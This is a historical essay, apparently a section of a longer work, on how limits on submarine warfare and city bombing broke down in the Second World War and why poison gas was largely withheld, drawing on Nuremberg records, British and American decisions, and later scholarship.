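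Germany began the Second World War with orders to follow the rule. On 3 September 1939, the first day of war with Britain, the submarine *U-30* torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The submarine's commander had mistaken the liner for an armed auxiliary, according to a speech by Admiral Karl Dönitz's counsel in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT* (1946). Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, put the man under arrest for carelessness. But the German government ordered secrecy, and Dönitz had the submarine's log altered. His counsel argued that this proved nothing about guilt, since admitting such sinkings might have turned neutrals into enemies. That is also a reason to think the rule still had some force, because the government lied to avoid angering other countries.

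The exceptions then widened quickly. On 21 September Germany allowed U-boats to attack any unlit ship at night in the English Channel, and on 17 October it allowed them to attack any enemy merchant ship. In January 1940 it added Greek ships around the British Isles, then all ships in part of the North Sea. From 18 January U-boats could attack nearly all ships close to enemy coasts wherever Germany could blame the loss on a mine. A naval staff paper of October 1939 had recommended staying within the law in principle, but taking any measure that might decide the war, even if this created new law.

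American admirals moved faster. At 5:52 p.m. on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, Admiral Harold Stark ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of naval officer Joel Ira Holwitt's book of the same name, describes the order as a reversal of the "freedom of the seas" that the country had defended since its founding. Holwitt shows that the navy had planned the campaign before the attack, so the order was not simply an angry response to it. StrategyPage's *Execute against Japan* finds his case convincing. American submarines sank 1,750 Japanese merchant ships, by the Japanese count in Papers Past's *Unrestricted Warfare*, and the United States lost 52 submarines and 3,505 men.

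### Dönitz at Nuremberg

The Allies tried Dönitz in 1945–46 for, among other things, waging unrestricted submarine warfare. His counsel, Otto Kranzbühler, obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes Kranzbühler as saying he wanted to show that the American navy had interpreted the London rules the same way the German navy had. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the first day.

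The tribunal declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on British armed merchant ships, because Britain had not only armed them but also put many in convoys, told them to report submarines by radio and ordered them to ram. But it found that sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones broke the protocol, because the states that drafted it knew about the zones of the first war and made no exception for them. It found that his orders not to rescue survivors also broke the protocol. The defence argued that rescue would endanger the submarine, but the judges replied that a commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship pass. They did not find it proved that Dönitz had ordered his crews to kill survivors.

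The tribunal found these breaches but based no part of Dönitz's sentence on them, citing Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak. It sentenced him to ten years on other grounds. The protocol remains in force, with 53 parties according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*.

### Why the limit gave way so early

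German submarines were still effective under restrictions in late 1916, so the usual explanation, that the rule made submarines almost useless and no navy at war could keep it, is too strong for that year. After the Sussex pledge, the commander of the German fleet recalled his U-boats from British waters because he saw no point in using them under the rule. The campaign resumed that autumn, still under restrictions, and monthly figures in WWI Today show average sinkings of about 326,000 tons from October to January, for the loss of ten boats in four months. Abandoning the rule roughly doubled the sinkings. Germany abandoned it because it believed it had to win by August 1917 and could not do so with half the sinkings. The usual explanation fits 1939 much better, because by then aircraft patrolled the sea and merchant ships carried radios.

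Arming merchant ships also weakened the rule. Because a submarine had to surface before it could search a ship, even an old gun on a freighter was a good defence, and shipowners had every right to fit one. Once many ships had guns, surfacing became too dangerous, and commanders had a reason to fire first. That gave the remaining ships a reason to arm. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before, but together they destroyed the distinction between warships and civilian vessels on which the rule depended. Commanders also had to judge the distinction through a periscope, often at night, which made it a poor barrier to escalation. If Kranzbühler's account is true, the *Athenia* was sunk because of such a misjudgement. But American planners had chosen unrestricted warfare before any Japanese freighter could fire on them, so a rule can fail without this second problem if obeying it is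 a large enough disadvantage.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on what each navy's culture had prepared it to do. Neither account explains why Germany held back for two years. The best explanation is American pressure. Germany retreated after American threats, which looks like deterrence. In January 1917 German leaders had no doubt that the United States would act on its threats, but they thought it would act too late to matter. Germany feared American action again in the Second World War. In January 1940, when U-boats already had permission to sink Greek ships on sight, German orders still exempted American ones.

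## How limits on bombing cities gave way between 1939 and 1945

Navies broke a rule that governments had agreed on in 1936, but governments never agreed on a rule for bombers. When war came in 1939, they promised one another to spare civilians without having settled what a bomber could lawfully attack. Within six years, American aircraft were burning Japanese cities one after another.

### The law and opinion of 1939

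The treaty law dated from 1907. Article 25 of the Hague Regulations on land warfare forbade the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase the delegates added to cover aircraft. The same conference renewed an older ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but Britain and the United States were the only great powers to accept it.

Parks (1990), in *Air War and the Law of War*, explains that "undefended" described only a town that an army could march into, so there was no reason to shell it. The word made little sense for a city far behind the front, because aircraft could not occupy it. During the First World War, British officials hesitated to put anti-aircraft guns around London in case the guns made the city "defended" and therefore open to attack. Parks thinks they misread the rule, but a rule that confused the people who had to apply it was a poor barrier to escalation.

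A commission of lawyers tried to replace it in 1923. Their draft (ICRC, *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War*, 1923) allowed aircraft to attack only military objectives, such as troops, depots, arms factories and military transport. It banned bombing to terrorise civilians, as well as attacks on any military objective that could not be hit without bombing the population indiscriminately. No state adopted the draft. According to the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law*, all the major powers criticised it as unrealistic.

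Parks attributes this to the draft's terms. Its list of military objectives left out steelworks, power stations and fuel stores, which air forces had already bombed in the First World War. It also judged an attack partly by where the bombs fell, which the defender's guns and fighters could affect. One critic argued that an airman whose bombs hit the target 5 percent of the time might win the war with that 5 percent, wherever the rest landed. In Parks's view, the law in practice had two principles: no deliberate attacks on civilians as such, and freedom to attack military objectives anywhere with ordinary care. Parks, a lawyer for the American army, reads the law permissively, but the British position was close to his. In June 1938 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that deliberate attacks on civilians were illegal, that airmen must be able to identify a military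 objective, and that they must take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby.

Some airmen thought that bombing cities was more humane than sparing them. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that bombing cities at the outset would end a war quickly and save armies from another slaughter in the trenches. In Britain, Air Marshal Hugh Trenchard defined a military objective in 1928 as anything whose destruction would help weaken the enemy's means of resistance and "determination to fight", which covers most of a city. Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *The most humane of all weapons*, coded the moral arguments in 79 articles from the *New York Times* and international law journals, most of them from between the wars. The arguments divided almost equally between protecting civilians and threatening them to shorten or prevent wars. This suggests that in the United States the limit was a disputed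 norm, well short of a taboo, because respectable people argued in public that breaking it would be more humane. The sample doesn't cover opinion in Germany or Japan.

### Promises with a condition

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments involved to declare that they would never bomb civilians or "unfortified cities". The cable that carried his appeal, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* (1939), made each government's restraint conditional on its opponents doing the same.

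Hitler accepted that day. Hansard's *War and Civilians German Declarations* (1939) gives his reply, which the British foreign secretary read to the House of Lords. Hitler wrote that his air force had orders to attack only military objectives, with the "self-evident prerequisite" that opposing air forces kept the same rule. The British government (1939) joined France in declaring a firm desire to spare civilians. All had now promised restraint, but they had not agreed what would count as a breach or who would decide whether one had happened.

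By the time Hitler replied, the invasion was already under way. German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1943). About two weeks later Hitler's headquarters announced that German forces would stop showing "excessive consideration" for open towns, according to the text the American chargé in Berlin cabled to Washington (*The Chargé in Germany (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, 1939). It claimed that Polish authorities had turned their own towns into battlefields by calling on civilians to fight in the streets. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) took the announcement as Germany's delayed answer to Roosevelt. Warsaw surrendered soon after a massive raid on 25 September. The 1907 rule gave it little protection because it was a defended city under siege, but in bombing it Germany abandoned its promise to attack only military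 objectives.

Britain did not respond by bombing German cities. Through the winter the Royal Air Force dropped leaflets on Germany and attacked warships, but not those in dock if the bombs might hit houses. Chamberlain's government had moral reasons for this, but it also wanted American sympathy and had fewer bombers than Germany. Britain gave up little by holding back while the armies in the west were not fighting.

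That changed on 10 May 1940, when Germany attacked France and the Low Countries. German bombers got lost that day and hit the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people. German propaganda blamed the Allies. On 14 May German commanders threatened to destroy Rotterdam unless its garrison surrendered. Talks were under way when the bombers arrived, so German troops fired red flares to turn them back. One formation saw the flares, but the other bombed the old centre and set it on fire. German officers could still describe the raid as support for their army, because Dutch soldiers held part of the city. Early Allied reports put the dead at 30,000, more than thirty times the likely number.

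The next day the British War Cabinet authorised bombing east of the Rhine, against oil plants and railways in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Ministers knew about Rotterdam, but the historian Richard Overy argues that the crisis in France moved them more than German raids did, because they hoped to draw German aircraft away from the battle. Ministers also knew that crews flying at night would miss their targets and kill civilians. British orders still forbade indiscriminate bombing, but the government no longer refused to attack where civilians were likely to die.

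On the night of 24 August, German crews looking for targets along the Thames dropped bombs on central London, although attacks there required Hitler's approval. Winston Churchill, now prime minister, sent bombers to Berlin the following night. On 4 September Hitler promised to wipe out British cities, and three days later the Luftwaffe began the Blitz, its eight-month campaign against London and other towns.

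Overy gives much less weight than popular accounts do to the navigational error said to have caused the Blitz. German bombs had already been falling on British towns for weeks, and the Luftwaffe was preparing to attack London as part of the invasion plan. The political scientist George Quester interpreted such exchanges as bargaining, in which each side used raids to signal what it would tolerate. Overy's account is more convincing, since one stray raid is a poor explanation for 57 consecutive nights of bombing, although the raids on Berlin may have affected the timing and gave Hitler a public justification.

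German orders for the Blitz still named docks, factories and railways as targets. In Coventry, aircraft and engine works stood among the houses, and the November raid killed 568 people. On 16 December, British bombers attacked the centre of Mannheim, a target the War Cabinet had approved as a reprisal. The raid killed 34 people, but it went further in principle than the German orders because crews no longer had to aim at a factory or railway yard.

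### The Butt Report and area bombing

For most of 1941 the Royal Air Force went back to attacking particular factories and railways, and its crews reported good results. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, doubted these reports and asked a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, to compare them with photographs the aircraft had taken while bombing. Butt examined more than 600 photographs from 100 raids in June and July. Of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion fell to one in ten over the Ruhr, which had industrial haze and heavy defences.

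Even these figures made the bombing look more accurate than it was. They counted any bomber that came within five miles of its target, an area of about 79 square miles, and left out the third of crews who did not claim to have reached the target. Of every 100 bombers sent out, about 67 claimed an attack and about 22 came within five miles. If the same share claimed an attack on raids to the Ruhr, about 7 came that close there.

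The government chose targets that crews could hit at night rather than give up night bombing. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially that of industrial workers. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, clarified that crews were to aim at built-up areas, not at targets such as dockyards or aircraft factories. Arthur Harris, the man most often associated with this policy, took over Bomber Command a week later.

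Cherwell then calculated that bombing could make about a third of the German population homeless by the middle of 1943. Two other scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought his estimate of the damage was five or six times too high. Like Holtzendorff's critics in 1916, they disputed the arithmetic but said little about whether the plan was moral.

The government was less open with the public. Ministers kept telling Parliament that the bombers aimed at military and industrial targets. In October 1943 Harris asked the Air Ministry to state plainly that the purpose of the bombing was to destroy German cities and kill German workers, and the ministry refused. Like Germany's concealment of the *Athenia* sinking, this suggests that the norm still had some influence. The government had stopped obeying it but expected voters, bishops or Americans to object if they knew.

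### From Hamburg to Hiroshima

Between 24 July and 3 August 1943 Bomber Command made four heavy night raids on Hamburg, and American aircraft attacked the shipyards by day. During the second British raid, in hot, dry weather, thousands of fires merged into a firestorm that killed people in their shelters. After Hamburg nobody could claim not to know what area bombing did, and the British tried to do the same to Berlin and other cities for most of the following winter.

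American commanders claimed to bomb differently. Before the war their air force had adopted a doctrine of precision daylight bombing against factories and other "vital centres", and in 1941 its planners objected to Britain's emphasis on civilian morale. Goddard and Larkin argue that this commitment was real but did little to save civilians. One American commander estimated that hitting a set of canal locks nine times would take more than 120 bombers and over 1,000 bombs, so "precision" against a single target meant saturating the area around it. Radar increased the danger to civilians by letting crews bomb through cloud, because the targets that showed up best on the screen were large railway yards next to housing.

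Precision bombing also led to heavy aircraft losses. At Schweinfurt, German defences shot down or damaged 198 of 291 American bombers. Goddard and Larkin point to such losses as evidence that the norm shaped American choices, since bombing at night would have been safer. But the generals may simply have expected factories to be better targets than houses, and some of them said so. Their letters also show concern for their service's reputation. General Carl Spaatz suspected that the British wanted the Americans "tarred with the morale bombing aftermath". That could damage the service's reputation only if the public still cared about the killing of civilians.

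These scruples counted for less in the Pacific. In December 1939 Roosevelt had described his country as "wholeheartedly condemning" the unprovoked bombing of civilians (*Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians*, 1939). By 1943 the American army was burning replicas of Japanese houses in the Utah desert to find out which incendiaries worked best. High-altitude raids on Japanese aircraft factories later failed, partly because of cloud and very strong winds. On the night of 9 March 1945 General Curtis LeMay sent more than 300 bombers to drop incendiaries on Tokyo from low altitude, burning about sixteen square miles of the city. The air force maintained that its objective was war industry, much of it in small workshops among the houses.

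LeMay's crews burned about sixty more cities in the next five months. The atomic bomb was aimed at the same kind of target. The officials who advised on its use wanted to hit a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. President Harry Truman told Americans that Hiroshima was "a military base". It contained an army headquarters, but the crew aimed at a bridge in the middle of the city.

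| Attack | Estimated deaths | Why the figures differ |
|---|---|---|
| Siege of Warsaw, 1939 | Commonly 20,000 to 25,000 | Shells killed many of them, and bombs alone probably killed far fewer |
| Rotterdam, 1940 | About 850 to 900 | Wartime claims reached 30,000 |
| Britain, 1939–45 | 60,595 | The count includes 8,938 people killed by flying bombs and rockets |
| Hamburg, 1943 | About 34,000 to 43,000 | Fire left many bodies impossible to count |
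| Dresden, 1945 | About 25,000 | David Irving claimed more than 135,000, then accepted 25,000 in 1966 |
| Germany, whole war | About 250,000 to 635,000 | The lowest figure covers only January 1943 to January 1945 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | About 84,000 to more than 100,000 | Refugees and destroyed records made counting difficult |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | About 70,000 to 140,000 | The higher figures include deaths up to the end of the year |
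| Nagasaki, 1945 | About 40,000 to 70,000 or more | As for Hiroshima |
| Japan, whole war | About 333,000 to 500,000 | The lower figure is from an American survey made soon after the war |

### Which causes mattered most

Accidents did the least to weaken the limits on bombing cities. The accidental bombing of Freiburg and the stray bombs on London gave governments a grievance, but the campaigns that followed depended on aircraft, crews and plans that were already in place.

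Reprisal was more important, because both Roosevelt's appeal and Hitler's reply had made each side's restraint depend on the enemy's. Each government could then describe its next step as an answer to the enemy's last one. Still, reprisal explains some decisions much better than others. The Mannheim raid was intended as a reprisal. But Britain's decision of May 1940 came before the Luftwaffe had made any sustained attack on British cities, and the directive of February 1942 came nine months after the Blitz had ended. Japan had bombed Chinese cities heavily, but it could not do anything similar to American ones.

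The British official historians, Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, stress that night bombers were too inaccurate to reliably damage any target smaller than a whole town. This explains the attacks on cities in 1942 well, but not those in the last year of the war. By then Bomber Command could hit railway yards and oil plants with some consistency, yet it still dropped about half its bombs on cities in the final three months of 1944.

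Britain also had no other way to hurt Germany. After its army left France in June 1940, Churchill wrote that only a devastating attack by heavy bombers could bring Hitler down, and from 1941 he had to show Stalin that Britain was fighting. The political scientist Alexander Downes finds that governments target civilians mostly when they are desperate to win a long war or to limit their own losses. The second motive fits Japan, where American leaders expected many Americans to die in an invasion. But when the Allies bombed Dresden in February 1945, their armies were already inside Germany and close to winning. The next month Churchill wrote in a memorandum that it was time to reconsider bombing German cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror", but he withdrew it when his air staff protested.

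A growing tolerance of enemy deaths kept the raids going after the original reasons had weakened. The historian Barton Bernstein argues that years of bombing had so changed American leaders' moral standards that few looked for a way to avoid using the atomic bomb on a city. John Dower emphasises racial hatred in the Pacific, and Goddard and Larkin also find that racism made the American public more willing to punish Japan. Michael Sherry stresses the habits of an organisation that measured success by acres burned. Tolerance cannot explain the first steps towards bombing cities, because it partly resulted from them. Chamberlain's ministers had worried about bombs falling on houses beside a dockyard, but five years later officials in Washington discussed destroying a city without anyone having to argue that attacking cities was acceptable.

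Jeffrey Legro instead attributes the loss of restraint to the culture of each air force before the war. Britain's air force had long believed in attacking the enemy's will to fight. Parks argues that the rules on bombing were weak from the start because they depended on the good faith of both attacker and defender, and the side that cheated could gain a large advantage. Rules on prisoners of war work tolerably well, by contrast, because the captor controls whether they are kept.

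### What came back after 1945

The Allies prosecuted nobody for bombing cities. Telford Taylor, an American prosecutor at Nuremberg, later explained that this was because both sides had done it, the Allies more successfully. The norm against bombing cities did not recover immediately after the war. The American air force's own assessment was that bombing destroyed at least half of most major cities in North Korea during the Korean War.

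The change was visible by the end of the Vietnam War. In December 1972 American aircraft dropped some 20,000 tons of bombs around Hanoi and Haiphong, roughly twice what Bomber Command had dropped on Hamburg in 1943. The Vietnamese authorities counted about 1,600 dead. The toll was limited partly because many residents had left and the bombs were more accurate, but also because crews had orders to avoid residential districts. The bombing still caused an international outcry.

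In 1977, a treaty known as Additional Protocol I prohibited attackers from treating separate military objectives in a city as one large target, as area bombing had done. It also forbids reprisals against civilians, and the ICRC confirms that its protections cover air attacks on targets on land. The United States never joined. Britain joined in 1998 but reserved a right to respond in kind if an enemy deliberately attacked its civilians, so its commitment remained partly conditional, like the promise of 1939.

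Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Keir Lieber use the collapse of this norm to predict how the nuclear taboo would fare. The norm against bombing cities has since partly recovered, and the wars since 2022 show both the recovery and its limits. No government now publicly defends killing civilians as a humane way to shorten a war, as Douhet's followers did. In Gaza, where Israel controlled the air, Israeli officials said they were attacking Hamas fighters and tunnels and warning residents to leave. Gaza's health ministry had nonetheless counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of November 2025, without separating fighters from civilians, and United Nations satellite analysts found damage to about four-fifths of all structures. This looks much like the change that Goddard and Larkin trace to the 1930s, when American airmen began to judge a raid much more by how they chose and aimed at targets than by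 how many civilians it killed.

The war in Ukraine offers mixed evidence of restraint. United Nations monitors had verified about 15,000 civilian deaths there by the end of 2025. The true number is higher, particularly because of the siege of Mariupol, but still far below the toll of the 1940s. Restraint may explain only part of the difference. Russia never gained control of the air over Ukraine's main cities, and long-range missiles are too expensive to use on the scale of the bombing that destroyed Hamburg.

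Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity system since October 2022. President Vladimir Putin presented the first large wave of strikes as retaliation for an explosion on the bridge to Crimea. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures, including the former defence minister, on charges that included directing attacks at civilian objects. No court took similar action over the raids of the 1940s. The strikes continued despite the warrants, and in January 2026 they left thousands of apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating. Ukraine has hit Russian refineries and some power facilities in turn. In March 2025 the two governments accepted a 30-day halt to attacks on energy sites, but within days each accused the other of breaking it.

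The list of lawful targets that the lawyers drew up in 1923 left out power stations, and airmen rejected it partly for that reason. Instead of listing targets, the 1977 treaty permits an attack on any object that contributes effectively to military action, if destroying it offers "a definite military advantage" and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Almost every power station supplies both factories and homes, so a government that wants to leave a city without heat can usually give a military reason for attacking its power stations.

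## Why poison gas was used in one world war and withheld in the next

The law was clearer on gas than on bombing, but Germany broke a treaty ban on gas within nine months of entering the First World War, and by 1918 all the main armies on the western front were firing gas shells. When the same countries fought again, the legal ban was hardly stronger, yet they kept their gas in storage even as they burned one another's cities.

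### The loophole at Ypres

Governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", in the words of the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. Nobody had yet built such a shell. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it would make little difference. It applied only in wars among states that had accepted it, and it lapsed if a state that had not accepted it joined the fighting.

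Armies in the First World War began with irritants. In *Gas Warfare*, Faith (2016) describes French troops firing tear-gas grenades in August 1914 and German gunners firing irritant shells at the British that October. At Bolimów, at the end of January 1915, the Germans fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians, according to WWI Today, but the cold made them nearly useless.

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine. The wind carried the gas over French and Algerian soldiers who had no masks. Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915* puts the French dead at over 1,000, well below the 5,000 in many popular accounts. The survivors fled, leaving a gap in the line that the Germans failed to exploit.

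Germany's defenders argued that releasing chlorine from cylinders did not violate the ban on gas projectiles. They added that France had used gas first, which was true of tear gas, and that chlorine was no crueller than blowing men to pieces with howitzers. But the Hague Regulations of 1907 also forbade "poison or poisoned weapons", however an army delivered them. Vec's *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law* describes how the legal argument that followed reached back to the centuries-old use of poisoned weapons. The claim about cruelty was the most dangerous to the ban, because if it was right, there was no reason to single out gas.

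Britain's war minister, Lord Kitchener, compared the Germans to the Dervishes he had fought in Sudan and promptly got the cabinet's permission to use gas too, according to The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay, date July 6 1944*. The British commander in France, Sir John French, condemned German gas as barbarous but soon changed his mind, History News Network recounts. In September his army released chlorine at Loos, and some of it drifted back over British troops.

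Germany attacked with phosgene that December. In July 1917 it introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin and can injure soldiers days after a bombardment. Faith gives estimates of 496,000 men killed or wounded by gas in the French, German, British and American forces, and warns that all such figures are unreliable. The United States had never accepted the 1899 declaration, so the ban formally lapsed when the country entered the war in April 1917. The main armies had already been ignoring the ban for about two years.

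### A ban with a right of reply

After the war, governments restored the ban partly by acting as if it had remained in force. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make gas on the ground that its use was already illegal. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon, with limits only on its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban instead. Price and Tannenwald think the other delegates agreed because the ban seemed to repeat existing law and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The resulting treaty, which also restated the submarine rule, never came into force, but diplomats reused its wording on gas three years later.

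On 17 June 1925, negotiators at a Geneva conference on the arms trade adopted a protocol banning the use of gas in war. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* explains that they could not find a legal way to regulate the chemicals while no treaty outlawed the weapon. They added bacteriological weapons to the ban because Poland insisted. Of the 44 delegations, 26 had authority to sign, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

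The Geneva Protocol allowed states to make and store gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, joined with reservations that bound them only towards other members, and only until an enemy used gas first. The United States and Japan signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until the 1970s. The 1939 promises about bombing also applied only until an enemy broke them, and they collapsed, so this condition alone does not explain why the limit on gas held and the limit on bombing failed.

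Memories of the trenches made people hate gas, and so did the claims of its own promoters. In Britain and America, chemical firms wanted tariffs and the gas-warfare services wanted to avoid being abolished, so both exaggerated what gas could do to a city. Their opponents repeated the same frightening stories to argue against gas. By the Munich crisis of September 1938, the British government had issued about 38 million gas masks to civilians. Yet gas is one of the easier weapons to defend against, and some people still thought it humane. Senator David Reed complained that the Geneva Protocol would force Americans to bayonet and machine-gun the next "savage race" they fought instead of "blinding them for an hour or so until we could disarm them".

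### Two British proposals

Historians usually attribute the restraint on gas in 1939–45 to a mix of fear of retaliation, doubts about its military value, dislike of it within the armed forces, and moral aversion. All four appear in British records, because British leaders twice considered using gas first.

In June 1940, with France collapsing, General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying gas on German troops if they landed in Britain, even if Germany had not used gas first. His colleagues objected strongly. The director of home defence cited the "incalculable moral advantage" of keeping Britain's pledge not to use gas first, and the effect of retaliation on a crowded island. Dill's subordinate, Major General Henderson, wrote that some of them would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won". But Churchill agreed with Dill, and the air force prepared aircraft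 to spray the beaches. Britain might well have broken its pledge on the first day of a German landing, but the Germans never landed. By October the chiefs of staff were asking for plans for "instant retaliation" to German gas, according to the Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940).

Churchill returned to the idea on 6 July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and he feared that the Allied armies might get stuck in Normandy. He asked for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether drenching German cities with mustard gas would benefit Britain. He would do so only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed the moral objection as "simply a question of fashion", since in the previous war everybody had used gas and regarded the bombing of open cities as forbidden, whereas now it was the other way round.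 The planners listed some sixty German cities. Lord Cherwell calculated that Britain had enough mustard gas to contaminate 900 square miles.

The chiefs of staff advised against using gas. They argued that it would divert bombers from a more effective campaign and would not decide the war, and that Germany might retaliate against England, elsewhere in Europe or against prisoners. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

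The British MP Julian Lewis, who has written a study of wartime planning, thinks the military chiefs alone stopped Churchill from using gas. In *Churchill and Gas*, Lewis (2013) says that the restraint on both sides was "entirely due to mutual deterrence" and points out that the chiefs' report contained no moral argument. He is right that the military reasons were enough to stop Churchill. But Churchill had asked for a report on the merits, from "sensible people" and not "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", so officers with moral objections had good reason to leave them out. The lack of moral argument in the 1944 report is therefore weak evidence that the officers had no such objections, especially given what Dill's colleagues wrote in 1940.

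Price and Tannenwald raise a harder problem for Lewis. Britain expected retaliation for bombing too, and bombed anyway, so why should retaliation with gas have been so much more frightening? Part of the answer is that the air force believed bombing could win the war. A government will accept retaliation to use a weapon it thinks decisive, but few British or American commanders thought gas was decisive. Admiral Ernest King, who led the American navy, said no chemical was as effective as high explosive, "pound for pound".

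Gas would have been very useful in some places, so low military value cannot fully explain why it was withheld either. After the war, an American expert concluded that German gas could have delayed the landings in France by six months (*Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II*, American Heritage, 1985). Churchill called the Normandy beaches the greatest temptation ever offered to the Germans, and thought only fear of retaliation had stopped them from using gas there.

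### The German nerve agents

Germany had a better weapon than Churchill knew. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist looking for insecticides at IG Farben, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. Nerve agents stop the body from controlling its muscles and can kill within minutes. A factory in Silesia made about 12,000 tons of tabun during the war. The Allies had nothing comparable and did not understand what Germany had until they captured the stocks in 1945.

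When Hitler asked in 1943 whether the enemy had nerve gases, Otto Ambros of IG Farben told him that it probably did, because chemists had published the basic research decades earlier. The Allies had none, so deterrence may have worked partly because Ambros was wrong. But the Allies could also deter Germany without nerve gas, because by 1944 they controlled the air and could have covered German cities with ordinary mustard gas.

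A moral taboo is an unlikely explanation for Hitler's restraint, because his government was murdering Jews with gas on an enormous scale. Some writers think he hated gas as a weapon because British gas had temporarily blinded him in 1918, but fear of retaliation is a simpler explanation, and it also explains why he killed with gas only people who could not retaliate with it. Fear of retaliation explains the last months of the war less well. By the spring of 1945 Hitler had little left to protect and was ordering the destruction of Germany's own bridges and factories, yet his army did not use the thousands of tons of nerve agent it still held. By then, with few aircraft or working railways left, and generals who wanted to surrender to the Americans, Germany might not have managed a gas campaign even if he had ordered one.

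### The American debate over Japan

The United States had the best opportunity to use gas without suffering for it. It produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents during the war and Japan only 7,500. Japanese soldiers were fighting from caves and tunnels, where gas would have worked very well. Price and Tannenwald cite this as a case in which America held back even though it faced no threat of retaliation.

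Only in the last three months of the war, after Germany surrendered in May 1945, could the United States use gas against Japan without fear of German retaliation. After the battle of Tarawa in November 1943, Major General William Porter, head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, asked to use gas in the Pacific. Major General Thomas Handy, of the army's Operations Division, refused because Germany might then use it against the coming landings in France. The British were still raising the risk of German retaliation in early 1945.

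The army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, then made the case to the secretary of war for using gas against Japan, arguing that it was no less humane than flamethrowers and phosphorus and that the army could keep it away from civilians. His planners admitted that Japan might gas Chinese civilians in return, but expected this to be limited. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied that President Roosevelt had ruled out first use. Roosevelt had said publicly in 1943 that the United States would "under no circumstances" use gas first, but he had died in April 1945. Marshall apparently never took his proposal to the new president, Harry Truman.

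The United States did not use gas against Japan, and this is the strongest wartime evidence for a restraint other than deterrence. American Heritage's account also shows how such a restraint can influence people who do not share it. While Roosevelt was alive, his known opposition kept some planners from seriously considering gas, so fewer proposals reached him. The same account suggests that the restraint was weakening. About three-quarters of Americans opposed using gas first in the middle of the war, but by mid-1945 nearly 40 percent supported it. Truman did not need to decide, because Japan surrendered in August, before the invasion planned for November.

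Marshall was also more reluctant to drop the atomic bomb on civilians than to use gas on soldiers, but his government dropped the bomb and withheld the gas. By August 1945 it had killed well over 100,000 civilians in ways it considered acceptable, and had not used gas against any Japanese bunkers. A norm against killing civilians would have led to nearly the opposite result.

### Ethiopia and China

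Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and within months was dropping mustard gas on soldiers and villagers. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. The Ethiopians had no gas, few masks and almost no aircraft. Italy argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation", not that gas was humane. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions over the invasion, but it never extended them to oil, and within three years Britain and France had recognised the conquest.

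Japan used gas in China from 1937. American officials attributed this to local commanders, as did a 1985 essay in American Heritage. The historian Yoshimi Yoshiaki later published Japanese army documents showing that headquarters in Tokyo had authorised it. In June 1942 Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in full if Japan continued. Japan kept using gas in China on a smaller scale, but almost never used it against American troops.

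As with the desert bunker, Italy and Japan used gas when they had no retaliation to fear. The taboo was too weak to restrain them by itself. The American decisions of 1945 suggest that it was stronger in the United States, so its strength has to be judged country by country.

### Price's history of the taboo

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price attributes the difference to how the ban began. He rejects the idea that people naturally recoil from poison. *Poison Weapons Taboo* contrasts his view with those of Michael Mandelbaum, who suggested that humans had evolved an inborn aversion to toxic substances, and John Ellis van Courtland Moon, who called the origins of the taboo "deep and ultimately mysterious". An inborn aversion may have helped, but it did not stop armies from using gas in 1915.

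In Price's account, luck played a large part in creating the taboo. Diplomats banned gas shells before anyone had an interest in keeping them, so later diplomats could claim to be confirming an old rule. Price and Tannenwald think the agreements of the 1920s would have been unlikely without the declaration of 1899. Armies had made the machine gun and the bomber part of their ordinary equipment and training, but the ban kept them from doing the same with gas. By 1939 gas had become a symbol, and any government that used it would be signaling what kind of war it was fighting.

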